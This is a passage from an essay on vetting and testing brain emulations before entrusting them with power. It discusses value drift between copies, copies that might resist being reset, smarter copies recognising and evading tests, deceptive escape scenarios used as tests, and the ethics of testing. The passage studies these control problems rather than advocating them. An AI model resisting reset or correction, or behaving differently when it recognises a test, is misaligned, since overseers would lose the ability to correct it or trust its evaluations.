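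Shulman's snapshots avoid the reading, but each is a state that nobody has tested. If every snapshot needed another 60 days of trials, Anna could absorb new experience only about six times a year. The testers could run fewer trials after small changes, but they would have to know which changes were small. One conversation might not change her values, while another might convince her that she alone could be trusted.

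The economist Robin Hanson doubted that resetting would be worthwhile. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that relying on brief copies of a single mind could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs become better at them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. He also thought that detecting and removing differences in values could be expensive, because these may not be separable from the rest of a large mind. If he is right, people who let their emulations learn freely would outcompete those who kept resetting them. Shulman himself warned that competition could push people to adopt changes that risked insanity or altered values.

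An emulation that became more intelligent would differ even more from the one that passed the tests. Turchin expects that an emulation would find it difficult to increase its own intelligence, because it would be a disorderly program of about a million gigabytes and its working memory would be no larger than a person's. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", a program too tangled to improve piece by piece. But she noted that engineers could try variations, as evolution did, and copy whatever worked. She warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Retesting would become more necessary but less reliable, because a more intelligent copy would probably also be better at recognising tests.

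Someone must also have the power to reset the copy. If the panel keeps that power, the emulation is still subject to a check, and the panel's members need vetting as much as Anna does. If nobody else has it, each copy must agree to its own deletion, perhaps just after deciding that its predecessors were wrong. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay on using emulations to make AI safe, warns that without countermeasures a copy would tend to drift from its original's state of mind. A copy that had drifted might see no reason to be reset.

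### Whether the copy is the person the panel vetted

Anna's decades of good conduct are evidence about her copy only if the copy works the way she did. Engineers may be unable to measure everything in her brain that matters, and might use machine learning to fill the gaps. Those parts would simulate her rather than emulate her, and might fail in new situations.

Several researchers discuss this danger in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan to emulate a human before 2040. One of them distinguishes human-like copies from merely "humanish" ones, which look and behave like people but work differently. He expects experiments to settle which kind engineers have made by checking whether a copy's responses have the same causes as responses in living tissue. The dialogue also notes that the software might not reproduce the way connections between neurons change, which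 could leave a copy unable to form new memories, like the patient H.M. after his brain surgery. Such a copy might drift very little, but it could hardly govern without forming new memories.

Suppose the panel's vetting has reduced the risk that Anna would abuse power to 2%, but there is a 10% chance that her copy differs from her in some important way. If a mind of unknown character has a 30% chance of abusing power, the copy's risk before any tests is:

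0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

More than half of that risk comes from the copying. Tests on the copy would still be informative, because they examine the mind that would hold power. But if that mind turned out to be nothing like Anna's, the panel could no longer rely on anything it knew about her.

One precaution would be to record Anna's responses to thousands of situations before the scan and compare them with her copy's. The engineers would have to keep these records out of the data they used to build the copy, or the copy might reproduce them. Even a perfect match would not show what the copy would do with powers that Anna never had.

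### What the tests might do to their subject

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation a company builds by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. The company deceives her into thinking she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, alter her mind and test her again. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold. One stage lasts about ten million years for her and just under two years for the company.

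The two philosophers argue that the company is liable to wrong Emma in ten ways: creating her for its own purposes, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her any political voice. They add that there may be other harms humans cannot imagine.

Some of these objections would be weaker in Anna's case. If the testers only observed her copies without altering them, they would not be brainwashing anyone. Anna could also consent before the scan, even to deception, which Emma could not do because she did not exist before the process began. Turchin's copy-positive template seems well suited to this.

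But Anna would be consenting on behalf of millions of copies, each of whom might change her mind. A volunteer in a medical trial can usually withdraw at any time. If a copy who believes that her husband has just died begs for the test to stop, the testers can comply only by ending her run or telling her the truth. If they told her, they would have to decide whether to keep her running as a person with a life of her own. If 1% of three million day-long trials caused serious distress, the copies would experience about 82 years of it in total.

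Whether deleting a copy kills someone depends on what makes a person survive. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. On some views, deleting a copy after a day and restarting her from her state the night before is no worse than forgetting a day. Bradley and Saad regard wholesale deletion as destroying a person. They consider keeping backups instead, but object that this would increase the number of minds created wrongfully, and that someone might eventually destroy the backups too.

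Bradley and Saad also reject the idea that pleasure could make up for the harm, since a pleasant life for one copy does nothing for another who suffered. Defenders of the tests could reply that releasing an untested emulation might be catastrophic for everyone. Bradley and Saad respond that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders in this way, and that the bar for such excuses should be very high. They think developers should delay building such minds until they have resolved these problems, though they do not claim that ethical testing is impossible. Delay seems right unless it would itself be disastrous, as some advocates of emulation fear.

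Mistreating the copies could also defeat the purpose of the tests. Once in power, Anna's copy would probably find out what the testers had done to the other copies, and might not forgive them.

### Choosing whom to scan

Someone's brain must be scanned into a computer before any of these tests can begin. If scanning still destroys the brain, the panel could not scan a million applicants and keep the best. It would have to choose a few by ordinary vetting, with all its weaknesses, and a candidate whose copies failed would exist only as a file that nobody should run.

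The choice of whom to copy would matter even if the tests worked well. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that some people's emulations, but not everyone's, would remain loyal to their originals in nearly all circumstances. Resetting an emulation also depends on having copied someone who would accept being reset. A saved copy of an untrustworthy person would be dangerous even before the first test, because anyone who stole the file or controlled the laboratory could run it untested.
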